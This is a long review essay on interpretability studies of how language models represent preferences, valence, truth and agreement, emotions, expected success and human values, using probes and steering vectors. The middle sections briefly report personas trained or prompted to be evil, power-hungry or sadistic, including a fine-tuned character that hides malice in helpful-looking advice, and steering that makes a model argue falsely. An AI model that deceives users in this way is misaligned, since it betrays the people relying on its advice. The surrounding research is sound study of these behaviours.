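To look for utilities inside the models, Mazeika and colleagues recorded a model's activations as it read one outcome at a time, then trained linear probes on them to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility. The probes are more constrained than the ordinary fit, which can give each outcome whatever utility best suits the data. Yet as models grew, the probes' accuracy in predicting choices approached that of the ordinary fit, so utility can be read from a direction in the activations, at least in large models.

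A direction can predict utility without representing it, though. If a model likes mathematics, a direction that detects mathematics will predict its choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* therefore distinguishes descriptive features from evaluative ones, which represent how favourable something is to the model in its current context. For an ice cream, being cold is a descriptive feature and being good is an evaluative one. The paper sets three tests for an evaluative direction: the direction should predict what the model prefers, its score for a task should change when the model's preference changes, and steering along it should change the model's choices.

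The researchers collected 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time, let each model choose one to complete, and fitted utilities to the choices. They then gave each model one task at a time and recorded its activation near the end of the prompt. The probe's inputs were these activations, so none came from a prompt that offered a choice between two tasks. The researchers trained the probe on 4,000 tasks, tuned it on another 1,000 and tested it on the remaining 1,000.

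With 5,376 coordinates per activation, an ordinary linear probe on Gemma could memorise all 4,000 training utilities. Ridge regression discourages this by penalising large weights. It chooses w and b to minimise

Σ (w · x_i + b − μ_i)² + α‖w‖²

where x_i is the activation for task i, μ_i is its utility, and the tuning tasks determine α. The resulting w is the preference vector. The table gives the correlation (r) between the probe's predictions and the fitted utilities. For the last column, the researchers left out one of 14 topics at a time and tested the probe on it.

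| Model | New tasks | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

The small drop on new topics is good evidence against the simplest descriptive explanation, that the probe had just learned which topics the model likes. But the probe seems to miss some of Gemma's preference information. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, found a correlation of 0.94 between repeated measurements of Gemma's fitted utilities. With that much noise, a perfect reading of the underlying preferences would score about √0.94 ≈ 0.97, well above the probe's 0.867. The remaining information might lie along other directions, take a nonlinear form, or need more training data to find. Comparing the probe with a more flexible predictor would help separate these possibilities, but the researchers tested only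 ridge probes.

The text-only baseline was another probe, trained on the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that turns text into vectors for search. Both preference probes outperformed it, by a wider margin on new topics. In a similar comparison in the earlier report, a probe on Gemma reached 0.82 across topics, a probe on Gemma before assistant training reached 0.63, and a small text encoder reached 0.35. A commenter objected that it was unfair to compare an encoder with 22 million parameters to a model with 27 billion. Using the 8-billion-parameter encoder instead raised the baseline almost to the score of Gemma before assistant training.

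So content explains a lot, and assistant training adds something that the encoder lacks. This could be a valuation but, as the report acknowledges, training may simply teach the model to collect information about a task at the end of the user's message, where the probe reads it.

The probe was trained only on task choices, but it also separated true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. The text encoder separated them about as well, so this result may not reflect a more general notion of good and bad.

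### Changing what the model prefers

The preference vector gives a cheese recipe a different score after someone tells the model that it hates cheese, whereas a purely descriptive direction should give it the same score. When the researchers added instructions such as "you adore cheese", changes in the probe's score for tasks on that subject correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. The correlation was 0.88 in a harder version where the instructions conflicted. For example, the model was told to love mathematics and dislike cheese, and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese.

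The subtlest version changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character loved or hated a particular subject. The researchers compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two biographies. The score for the task on that subject shifted most in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

These results show that the score depends on the context as well as the task. They are weaker evidence that the score measures preference, because a feature that tracks whether the prompt describes this subject favourably would pass all three versions.

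One test compared scores with and without an evil persona, using a prompt that described a man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with benign ones on the same topics and wrote the start of a compliant reply to each. They measured the score at the end of each partial reply, then subtracted the benign score from the harmful one in each pair.

| Harmful score minus benign score, Gemma-3-27B | Default assistant | Evil persona |
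|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The preference vector's gap reversed, while the encoder's shrank by more than two-thirds but did not reverse. The words of the conversation therefore account for a good part of the change, and only the reversal needs another explanation. The encoder's scores can also reverse, as they did for true and false statements under an instruction to lie. A control persona, an AI that claims to have an inner life but is not malicious, narrowed the preference vector's gap without reversing it.

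The reversal in the table occurred in only one of four conditions, on Gemma at the end of the reply. The gap narrowed on Qwen, and on Gemma at the end of the user's message, but harmful requests still scored lower. At the end of the user's message, the text encoder separated harmful requests from benign ones better than the preference vector did.

### Steering the choice

To test whether the preference vector controls Gemma's choices, the researchers put two tasks in a prompt, added the vector to the model's activations at the tokens of one task, and subtracted it at the tokens of the other. At a strength of 6% of the typical activation length, Gemma chose a given task with a probability of about 0.99 when they added the vector at that task's tokens and about 0.01 when they subtracted it there. The effect was about as strong when one task was harmful and the other benign. Random vectors of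 the same length had no effect.

The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, and 38 of the 150 test pairs included a task they had already used to choose the layer. Neither of these small flaws is likely to explain an effect that covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. The effect does depend on the layer, since steering worked best at layer 23 and reading at layer 32. In the earlier report, steering with a vector taken from layer 31, at about half the strength, shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points, even though the pairs were selected because the model was undecided on them.

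Steering only one of the two tasks had roughly half the effect. When both tasks were benign, steering one down reliably made Gemma avoid it, but steering one up made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. The researchers suggest that Gemma already values most benign tasks about as highly as it can.

Steering along the probe's direction has not been shown to control choices in Qwen, although the probe predicted utilities slightly better there than on Gemma. At the layer where the probe worked best (r = 0.946), steering changed the choice probability by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. Five other layers did no better, and the effect never exceeded 0.17, even at forced strengths of up to twice the typical activation length. The pilot used only 10 pairs, but that is enough to rule out an effect close to the one on Gemma.

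The paper's suggested explanation is Qwen's architecture, which sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Another suspect is the way the researchers chose the vector. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness and sentiment in three smaller models, using a family of directions proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference in means, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that avoids coordinates with much irrelevant variation, which helps a probe. A very large λ gives the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions scaled to disturb the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that steered best were closer to the difference in means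 than the directions that read the concept best.

Ridge regression has the same structure, with α corresponding to λ. The researchers picked the α that predicted utilities best, so Sadeghi and Becker's result suggests that the researchers' vector was probably not the best one for steering. This made no practical difference on Gemma. It is not known whether a larger α would make steering work on Qwen.

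### Seven personas

The researchers tested whether a probe trained on Gemma's default assistant could also read the preferences of six other personas: the evil persona, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, and the AI with an inner life. The probe would be useless for these personas if each had entirely separate machinery for preferences. The researchers chose the six from a larger set so that their preferences would differ.

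If the assistant and a persona prefer similar tasks, the probe could predict the persona's choices just by predicting the assistant's, so a raw correlation would be misleading. The baseline is therefore the correlation between the assistant's utilities and the persona's. For the evil persona, this baseline was −0.146, while the predictions of the assistant's probe, applied to activations recorded under that persona, had a correlation of +0.243 with the persona's utilities. The probe must have captured some information about the evil persona's own preferences, but not much, since a correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6% of the variance.

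The comparison came out the same way for all 42 ordered pairs of the seven personas (including the assistant), with an average correlation of about 0.44. But the probes were still heavily biased towards the persona they were trained on. Across the 30 pairs without the assistant, a probe's predictions for a new persona correlated at 0.67 with the training persona's utilities and only 0.43 with the new persona's. Spreading the same 2,000 training tasks over four personas instead of one raised the average transfer from 0.49 to 0.71, which suggests that a probe trained on a single persona learns a good deal that is specific to that persona.

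The evil persona's result is also fragile. The earlier report used the same cruel character and found a correlation of −0.16, not +0.243. Its probe read a different token at a neighbouring layer and was trained on different tasks, and any of these differences might explain the change of sign.

Probes trained separately on each persona point in quite different directions, with an average cosine of 0.09 and a maximum of 0.31. The researchers argue, correctly, that this does not imply different underlying features, because perpendicular probes can give identical scores if they read duplicate copies of one signal. But they have found only partial overlap in what the vectors read, not one vector that all the personas share. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports a similar result for character traits. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness varies with the persona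 under which it is extracted, and probes and steering work less well as a result.

Steering with the assistant's vector transferred to the other personas far better than reading preferences from it did. On average across the six personas, steering moved the probability of choosing the favoured task from about 0.05 to 0.95. In open-ended conversation, it seemed to strengthen whichever character was active, so the vector does not represent good or evil as such. Under the evil persona, a judge model's average rating of how evil the replies were rose from 3.14 to 4.9, while for the default assistant it stayed at 1.02, the bottom of the scale.

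### Preference or compliance

These results are also compatible with the vector tracking only compliance with the persona prompt. Harmful tasks fit an evil prompt and cheese fits a prompt about loving cheese, so a vector that tracked fit with the prompt would produce the same scores as one that tracked the model's preferences.

The researchers' main reply is that steering can make a persona go against its prompt. When they added the vector to a benign task, the evil persona chose that task. If the vector increased obedience to the prompt, the evil persona should have chosen the harmful task whichever one they steered. So the vector isn't a general urge to obey, but it could still label a task as the one the prompt calls for. Adding such a label to a benign task would mislead an obedient model into choosing it.

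Other parts of the reply are stronger. The probe was trained on the default assistant, which had no persona prompt to comply with, although the paper acknowledges that a compliance feature could still correlate with the assistant's preferences. The conflicting instructions about mathematics and cheese do not dictate an answer, yet the probe tracked how the model resolved them. The strongest evidence comes from versions of Llama-3.1-8B that were given their characters through extra training instead of a prompt. A probe trained on the ordinary Llama beat the baseline for all 11 characters, including one trained to hide malice in helpful-looking advice, for which the probe scored 0.25 against a baseline of −0.14.

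In a second attempt to train the character into the weights, neither probe predicted the other persona's preferences. After the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, the assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe correlated at +0.05 with the assistant's. Simple compliance with a persona prompt cannot explain the Llama results, but the paper does not claim to rule out every explanation based on instruction-following or on how much a task stands out in its context.

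A commenter on the earlier report had raised a version of the second worry, suggesting that the probe might detect what the model's answer is likely to focus on, as it might for any text, rather than what the model values. The author replied that the probe scores each task without a competing task present. This partly addresses the worry, but a model that sees only one task still has to decide whether to do it or refuse, so it could still have a feature for "this is what the answer will be about".

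### Other directions that carry preference

The researchers claim only that some direction predicts and steers preferences, and their follow-up experiments show that it is not the only one. They applied INLP, which repeatedly removes a probe's direction and trains a new probe, to Gemma's activations, starting with the preference vector. Predictions for new tasks on familiar topics hardly got worse, but those for new topics collapsed after the first removal. The paper concludes that later directions reflect facts about particular topics and that only the original vector carries a general preference signal.

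Across 20 prompted personas, the second direction predicted utilities about as well as the original vector, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. A third direction reached about 0.50 for personas with positive interests, but only 0.16 for those whose prompts inverted the model's usual preferences. The paper infers that shifts in preference between personas occupy at least two dimensions. INLP's count of directions is unreliable, and the second direction may predict well partly because the topics were familiar, but these results still fit badly with the idea that one number captures all of a model's preferences.

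The researchers also removed the preference vector from every token while Gemma was choosing. Its choices stayed the same 98–99% of the time, even when the vector was removed at the layer where steering was most effective. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75–96% the same. Their explanation is that many directions contribute to the choice, so removing this one has little effect, while a random direction may overlap with several that matter.

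The random result is odd, because a random direction should overlap very little with anything the model uses. The few extremely large coordinates may explain it. A random direction puts some weight on all of them, whereas a ridge probe can give them little weight, so removing the random direction may change the activations more. If so, the random control doesn't show how many directions the choice depends on. The finding that Gemma's choices barely depend on the preference vector would still hold, and removing a larger set of preference-predicting directions together would show whether they depend on any of them.

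Part of the signal that determines a model's choice between two tasks is independent of the tasks themselves. The researchers ran Gemma on a pair of tasks, copied its activations at the end of the user's message, and pasted them into a run with the same tasks in the opposite order. This reversed the model's choice about 84% of the time. When they replaced both tasks in the second prompt with unrelated ones, the pasted activations still changed the choice about 31% of the time, by making Gemma pick the task in the position it had chosen in the first run. This part of the signal means something like "take the first one", which a utility for an individual task could not represent.

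## Is there a single good–bad axis behind different judgments?

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* found a preference vector in Gemma that also separated true statements from false ones. A text encoder did so about as well, so the separation may be a side effect of wording. If it isn't, a model might use one general scale of approval to pick tasks, give opinions, check facts and react to news. Some neuroscientists propose something similar for people in common currency theory, which holds that the brain converts very different rewards into a single code so that it can compare them.

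*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* argues that language models have a single good–bad axis behind different judgments. It calls this the Valence-Assent Axis because the same direction is supposed to carry both valence (what is good) and assent (what is true).

### Good and true in Qwen2.5-14B

The researchers asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for its opinion on 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." In one version the model answered A for support or B for opposition, and in another it gave a number from 0 to 9. They recorded its activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and defined the axis as the first principal component of these activations. Because this method does not use labels, it could easily have produced an axis for topic or phrasing. To make the axis more likely to reflect the model's verdict, they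 built it from 134 statements, about half of which the model supported and half of which it opposed.

At layer 28 of 48, the first component explained 26.3% of the variance, and its scores correlated at 0.892 with the model's decisions. No other component had a correlation above 0.3 in either direction. The decision was therefore the largest single source of variation, although the other components explained nearly three-quarters of the variance. The second component seemed to track how strong the opinion was.

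The researchers then tested the axis on judgments they had not used to build it. Steering along it changed whether the model called news headlines positive or negative. They also had the model classify 80 words, such as "gain" and "loss", as positive or negative, and took the first principal component of those activations as a separate valence axis. The words' scores on the two axes had a correlation of 0.964. When they repeated this with 100 statements about the alphabet (such as "a" comes before "b"), which the model had to call right or wrong, the correlation was 0.995. With simple sums it was 0.988.

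### Similar scores from different directions

Quite different directions can give nearly identical scores on one set of items, so a correlation of 0.995 between scores doesn't show that the two axes are the same direction. Suppose a truth axis points along (1, 0) and an opinion axis along (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. Two true statements have activations (10, 1) and (10, −1), and two false ones have (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The scores are 10, 10, −10 and −10 on the truth axis, and 6.8, 5.2, −5.2 and −6.8 on the opinion axis, which gives a correlation of 0.99. The correlation is high because the true and false statements are so far apart along the truth axis that any direction with a reasonable overlap with it separates them in the same way.

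The study's comparison has this structure, because each comparison axis is the first principal component of the items it is tested on. Let λ be the variance of the items along that axis, c its cosine with the opinion axis, and v the variance along the part of the opinion axis that is perpendicular to it. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then

r = c / √(c² + (1 − c²) v/λ)

When v is tiny compared with λ, r is close to 1 for almost any positive c.

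The researchers also compared the directions by correlating their coordinates. For vectors with this many coordinates, the correlation is nearly the same as the cosine. For Qwen2.5-14B, the similarity was 0.556 for word valence and 0.640 for truth. With c = 0.64, the formula gives the reported 0.995 if v is about 0.7% of λ. The table shows the results for all eight models. Its second column gives the similarity between the opinion axes from the A-or-B version and the 0-to-9 version.

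| Model | Opinion axis in two formats | Word valence: scores | Word valence: directions | Truth: scores | Truth: directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.748 | 0.991 | 0.617 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.852 | 0.992 | 0.684 | 0.989 | 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.761 | 0.964 | 0.556 | 0.995 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.731 | 0.861 | 0.473 | 0.994 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.779 | 0.950 | 0.595 | 0.988 | 0.606 |
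| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.755 | 0.985 | 0.555 | 0.741 | 0.382 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.703 | 0.993 | 0.677 | 0.950 | 0.511 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.743 | 0.873 | 0.327 | 0.947 | 0.521 |

These similarities are far too high for chance. The second column is a fairer standard than 1 because it shows how much an axis changes when only the answer format changes. By that standard, the truth axis in Qwen2.5-14B is quite close to the opinion axis. In Qwen2.5-3B, the truth axis is closer to the opinion axis than the opinion axis from the other answer format is. The gaps are much larger in Llama and Mistral. The judgments therefore share a sizeable component, but each also has a large component of its own. The researchers accept that the axes are not identical, but they call the relationship "near-perfect alignment", which is accurate for the scores but not for the directions.

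### Truth or agreement

The judgments might share a signal of agreement, since every task ends with the model approving or rejecting something and the researchers measured the activations just before it did.

The results on truth fit this explanation well. In seven of the eight models, the axis predicted the model's own answers about the alphabet better than the correct ones. Gemma-2-9B was right only 51% of the time, and the axis predicted its answers perfectly (AUC 1.000) but the correct answers less well (AUC 0.706). Qwen2.5-72B was the exception, with an AUC of 0.938 for its own answers and 0.999 for the correct ones. The researchers chose the word "assent" for this reason, and the finding that good and true share an axis is better read as good sharing an axis with what the model endorses.

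Some controls rule out simpler explanations of the axis. Steering along it also worked on headlines, where the options were M and N, and on the 0-to-9 scales, so the axis doesn't just mean "say A", the option that always stood for support. Nor does it just mean "pick the earlier option", because although A and M both come first, approval is the later end of the numerical scales. The researchers also had the model choose between two words with no question attached. Steering changed its choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on choices such as "apple" or "banana".

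None of these controls separates goodness from agreement. "Support", "positive", "right" and a high number are all affirmative answers, and "correct" also expresses agreement. The fruit choice has no affirmative option, so an agreement axis shouldn't affect it either. A reversed question, such as whether a headline about an earthquake is *negative*, would separate the two. The answer should then be yes even though the event is bad, so the test would show whether the axis tracks agreement or goodness. The study includes no reversed questions.

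The truth direction a researcher finds also depends on whether the prompt asks a question. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on bare statements about cities and on prompts that asked whether the same statements were correct. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two kinds of probe were almost perpendicular, whereas probes from differently worded questions were closely aligned. An axis found while a model is judging whether a statement is correct may therefore be specific to that task, and researchers might learn little from it about how the model represents truth when it is only reading.

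The truth items were also unusually simple. Probes trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones, and *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) cites earlier evidence that truth therefore needs two dimensions, one of which encodes whether the sentence is affirmative. In the small models it studied, a single axis also fell further behind a full probe when the model had not learned a larger share of the facts. Statements that one letter comes before another contain no negation and require almost no knowledge, so they are the kind of statement on which a single axis is most likely to work.

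The steering experiments are another reason to think the axis represents agreement rather than pleasantness. The researchers asked the model to reason first and then say whether one word comes before another in the alphabet. When they steered it towards the wrong answer, the model falsely argued that "ice" comes before "house" because i comes before h. In a test on general knowledge, stronger steering against the correct answer produced more of these consistent but false arguments in all eight models. Making the model more inclined to agree with a claim about the alphabet would make the claim seem true, whereas making the claim more pleasant should not. The researchers expect the axis to matter little for a question like "3 + 8 = ?", which contains no claim to agree or disagree with, but they did not test this.

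### Pleasant and unpleasant emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers can use emotions to study how a model represents good and bad without asking it for a judgment. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories, covering 100 topics, about a character feeling that emotion. To get one vector per emotion, the researchers averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, then over all the stories for that emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. They also projected out the main components of variation in emotionally neutral text, to remove features unrelated to emotion.

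The first principal component of these vectors accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated calm, reflective states from intense ones such as anger. Psychologists call these two dimensions valence and arousal. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a study of human ratings, the first component correlated with rated pleasantness at 0.81, and the second correlated with rated arousal at 0.66.

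If the variance were split evenly over the 170 possible components, each would account for about 0.6%, so a share of 26% is substantial. But valence and arousal together leave 59% of the variance unexplained. Fear and anger, for example, are both unpleasant and intense, so describing them only by valence and arousal would lose much of the difference between them.

Valence is also more robust than arousal. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found both components in a model without assistant training, but the second component no longer lined up with arousal when the components were refitted to only the 45 emotions with human ratings. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), the first component of a set of emotion vectors correlated at 0.89 with the model's own valence ratings, and a combination of several components reached 0.97. Some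 of this gain may come from fitting more weights. Any remaining gain would mean that even valence does not lie exactly along the first component.

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the emotion vectors affect choices. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from helpful to unsafe, and had Claude choose between the two activities in every pair, in both orders. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of choosing x over y is

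P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_y − E_x)/400))

"Be trusted with something important to someone" had an Elo score of 2465, compared with 1374 for formatting data into tables and 583 for helping to defraud elderly people. In separate prompts, the researchers asked how Claude would feel about each activity and measured the emotion scores on the words describing it. The Elo scores correlated with the scores for "blissful" at 0.71 and with those for "hostile" at −0.74.

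For the steering test, they added an emotion vector to the activations on half the activities and left the other half alone. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Against an evenly matched alternative, these shifts would change the chance of choosing an activity from 50% to about 77% for "blissful" and 15% for "hostile". Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion's scores had predicted preference before steering.

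This is good evidence that the model uses something in these vectors when it chooses, but not that each of the 35 emotions contributes. The correlation could be just as high if each vector affected choices only through its valence component, with pleasant emotions raising preference and unpleasant ones lowering it. Removing that component from each vector and steering with the remainder would show whether anything else matters. The average shifts were also small compared with the 1,882-point gap between the best and worst activities, even though the steering was strong, at half the typical activation length across several layers. In the task-choice experiments on Gemma, a preference vector at 6% of the typical length controlled the choice almost completely. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but these results give no reason to think that the emotion vectors contain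 the whole of a preference.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant at a particular token, so an emotion score is not a lasting measure of the thing described, either. When a user reported feeling great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the "terrified" score was higher than for a safe dose. Across eight prompts in which the user's feelings differed from those suited to a reply, emotion scores at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with scores just before Claude's reply. For example, the valence changes between those two points when a sad message calls for a warm answer.

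Good and bad news also may not share the same mechanism. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, found that they had their strongest effects at different layers in three small models, although steering could still move neutral messages towards a positive response.

### Expected success in Qwen3-8B

A model can also represent how well its own work is going, which is "value" in the reinforcement learning sense. *The Value Axis* looked for this representation in Qwen3-8B.

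The researchers needed text in which the prospect of success changes at a known point, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations around a guessing game. A player must rewrite paragraphs to meet a secret criterion, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded (+1) or failed (−1). Eventually the player works out the criterion and gets every later paragraph right on the first attempt. The researchers took the first paragraph after this discovery and split it at the token that satisfies the criterion, such as the dash, which is where the player earns the point.

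At each layer, the value axis is the difference between the mean activation on the text after that token and the mean activation on the text before it, averaged over the conversations. A piece of text is scored by its tokens' average cosine with this axis. At layers 21 and 22, this score separated the two halves of the paragraph with an AUC above 0.95 for 25 criteria that the researchers had not used to build the axis. This result alone is not very convincing, because the rewarded half comes later in the paragraph for every criterion, so an axis for position would also separate the halves.

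The tests outside the game are stronger. The researchers had Qwen solve competition mathematics problems, then asked whether its answer was correct. The axis scored higher on "yes" than on "no". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, "no" scored higher, so the axis does not simply detect affirmative words. A similar control would help with the Valence-Assent Axis. Scores were also lower in solutions where the model backtracked to correct itself, and they dropped just before it did. Steering towards high value made the model more confident and less likely to backtrack, and steering towards low value had the opposite effect.

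In code, correct solutions scored higher on the axis than versions with bugs, syntax errors or shuffled lines. They also scored higher than versions that differed only in having single-letter variable names. That gap was moderately large, at 0.69 standard deviations. The renamed versions still work, so either the model represents such code as less reliable, or the axis partly tracks how clear and ordinary the code looks.

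Expected success is different from desirability. To test which one the axis tracks, the researchers trained 50 copies of Qwen to prefer a particular word, such as "accordion", when choosing from a short list. When the preferred word appeared in the assistant's response, it ranked above the other options on the axis in 36.2% of trials, up from 21% before training. But when the word was only listed in the user's message, which was tested in a subset of ten models, the rate hardly changed, going from 19.3% to 20.2%. The axis seems to reflect whether the model has made the choice that training rewarded, rather than how desirable the option is.

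Steering confirmed this. The researchers added varying amounts of the value axis to an option in the user's message. The untrained model chose that option most often, about 38% of the time, with almost no steering, and less often as they steered further in either direction.

Steering along the value axis could have failed for many reasons, but steering along a second axis from the same guessing games did change Qwen's choices. To build this "boundary" axis, the researchers took the average activation in the paragraph just after the first positive feedback and subtracted the average in the previous paragraph, where the player first meets the criterion. Steering an option along the boundary axis raised its selection rate slightly, from 37.7% to 44.1%. The method can therefore influence Qwen's choices, and the value axis is the wrong direction for doing so. The researchers suggest that the boundary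 axis represents something more general, such as how good something is or how likely it is to win the user's approval.

The model's scores for real user requests also show that this axis has little to do with moral value. Requests to extract a figure from a supplied text and return it in a fixed format scored among the highest. The lowest-scoring requests included "is Taiwan China?" and one for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*. The synopsis request is morally harmless, but it gives the model no clear test of success.

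### One axis or several

The value and boundary axes show that a single model can have separate directions for two things that might both be called good. *Value Entanglement* tested this more broadly by comparing moral, grammatical and economic value within the same models. It used 17 sentences about actions, from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer drugs, each written at four levels of grammatical error. Another set added a background object, such as a cheap or expensive watch. Human ratings of the sentences' morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated, at 0.05.

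For each kind of value, the researchers built a difference-in-means direction from other examples and scored the sentences along it. In Qwen2.5-7B, moral and grammatical scores had a correlation of up to 0.75, but while morality affected the grammatical scores, grammatical errors did not affect the moral ones. Moral and economic scores correlated positively at some depths and strongly negatively at others, reaching −0.80. Neither the one-way influence nor the change of sign would make sense if all three directions measured one general goodness.

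The researchers then reversed each activation's component along the moral direction d while the model was rating sentences, replacing h with h − 2(d · h)d. They reversed the component because removing it had not reliably affected the moral ratings. If grammatical and economic judgments depended on the same axis, they should have become worse, but they became more accurate. The moral signal had been interfering with the economic judgments. In Qwen2.5-7B, reversing it raised the correlation between the model's estimates of economic value and actual prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55.

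So the best comparisons within a single model favour several overlapping axes. The overlap can be large, as it is between opinion and truth in the smaller Qwen models, and it can affect behaviour. It may also extend to emotions and expected success. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* trained models in mazes designed to have no emotional meaning and extracted vectors for rewarded and punished paths. The punishment vector aligned with negative emotion concepts and promoted words about failure and impossibility, and steering with it produced negative self-reports. The paper interprets the axis as an estimate of how well the model is doing relative to its goals, which is close to what the value axis measures. But two vectors can align only partly, as the Valence-Assent results show, so this is not evidence that success and pleasantness share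 one direction.

Nobody appears to have compared the four main candidates in one model. The preference vector comes from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, the Valence-Assent Axis from an older group of models, the emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the value axis mainly from Qwen3-8B. Cosine similarity isn't meaningful between vectors from different models, and their scores may not agree either. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* built a pleasantness axis with the same method in 14 models. Its correlation between models averaged 0.995 within the Qwen3 family but only 0.585 across families.

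A proper comparison would compute all four directions at the same layer and token of one model, then test them on cases where the kinds of goodness conflict. A model that correctly confirms a death is agreeing with a true statement about something unpleasant. Writing an easy scam email could combine high confidence of success with a preference against the task, while a very hard mathematics problem might combine low confidence with a preference for it. If there were a single good–bad axis, it would give one score in each case, and steering along it would change agreement, emotion, confidence and choice together.

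## How many directions do distinct human values and moral concerns need?

A single good–bad axis cannot separate benevolence from independence of mind, since most people approve of both. To find such distinctions, researchers usually take a list of values or moral concerns from psychology and find one direction for each item. A list of 20 values gives 20 vectors, but those vectors could all lie in a plane, span 20 dimensions, or span some number in between.

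### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's theory arranges ten basic values in a circle and sorts them into four groups: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. Adjacent values, such as benevolence and universalism, share a motive, while opposite values, such as benevolence and power, conflict. A finer version has 20 values in the same order.

If a model reproduced the circle exactly, value i would be a direction at angle θ_i in a plane, and the cosine between two values would be

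cos(θ_i − θ_j) = cos θ_i cos θ_j + sin θ_i sin θ_j

The right-hand side uses only two numbers per value, so two dimensions are enough for any number of values. If the 20 values are evenly spaced, adjacent values are 18° apart on the circle. The theory specifies their order more firmly than their spacing, so the cosines below are approximate predictions.

| | Caring | Protecting nature | Freedom of thought | Dominance |
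|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | −1 |
| Protecting nature | 0.81 | 1 | 0.59 | −0.81 |
| Freedom of thought | 0 | 0.59 | 1 | 0 |
| Dominance | −1 | −0.81 | 0 | 1 |

Real value vectors often also share a component, for example because every text that expresses a value sounds more committed than the text it is contrasted with. If this component makes up a fraction c of each vector's squared length, the cosine between two vectors becomes c + (1 − c) cos(θ_i − θ_j). At c = 0.6, caring and dominance have a cosine of +0.2, although they are still on opposite sides of the circle.

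A part shared by all the value vectors may explain one result that seems to contradict the circle. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe for each of the ten values on pairs of texts written by GPT-4o. In each pair, the characters acted on the value in one text and against it in the other. Both texts had the same setting, because otherwise those about security mentioned digital and financial matters so often that the probe picked up those topics too. At layer 15 of Llama-2-7b-chat, values in the same group had similar vectors, as the theory predicts, but so did some opposed values, such as security and self-direction. Jin and colleagues concluded that the model's understanding of values partly conflicts with people's. But they didn't subtract the vectors' average before comparing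 them, so a shared part could have hidden the opposition.

Subtracting the average also forces some pairs of values to have negative cosines, whether or not the values conflict. The centred vectors add up to zero, so if there are 20 of them with equal lengths, the cosines between them must average −1/19, or about −0.05. So it matters which pairs have negative cosines, not just that some do.

### Do steering vectors reproduce the circle?

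*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested the circle with 20 values and seven steering methods. Each training example has a question, an answer that expresses the value, and a value-neutral answer. Most of the value-expressing answers come from a collection of arguments that people labelled with values, and a language model wrote nearly all the neutral ones. For each method, the researchers defined a value's direction as the average shift the method causes in the residual stream at one layer. They subtracted the average of the 20 directions from each one, computed the cosine for all 190 pairs, and measured the rank correlation between these cosines and those the circle predicts.

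Four of the methods start from the difference between activations on the two kinds of answer. The simplest uses the difference in means, and another takes the same difference using features from a sparse autoencoder. The other three methods search for a vector that makes the model favour the value-expressing answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B before assistant training. The last column shows how much more often the model chose the value-expressing answer from two options.

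| Method | Starting point | Rank correlation with the circle | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder (SAS) | Activation differences | 0.51 | 10.0 |
| Difference in means (CAA) | Activation differences | 0.46 | 11.7 |
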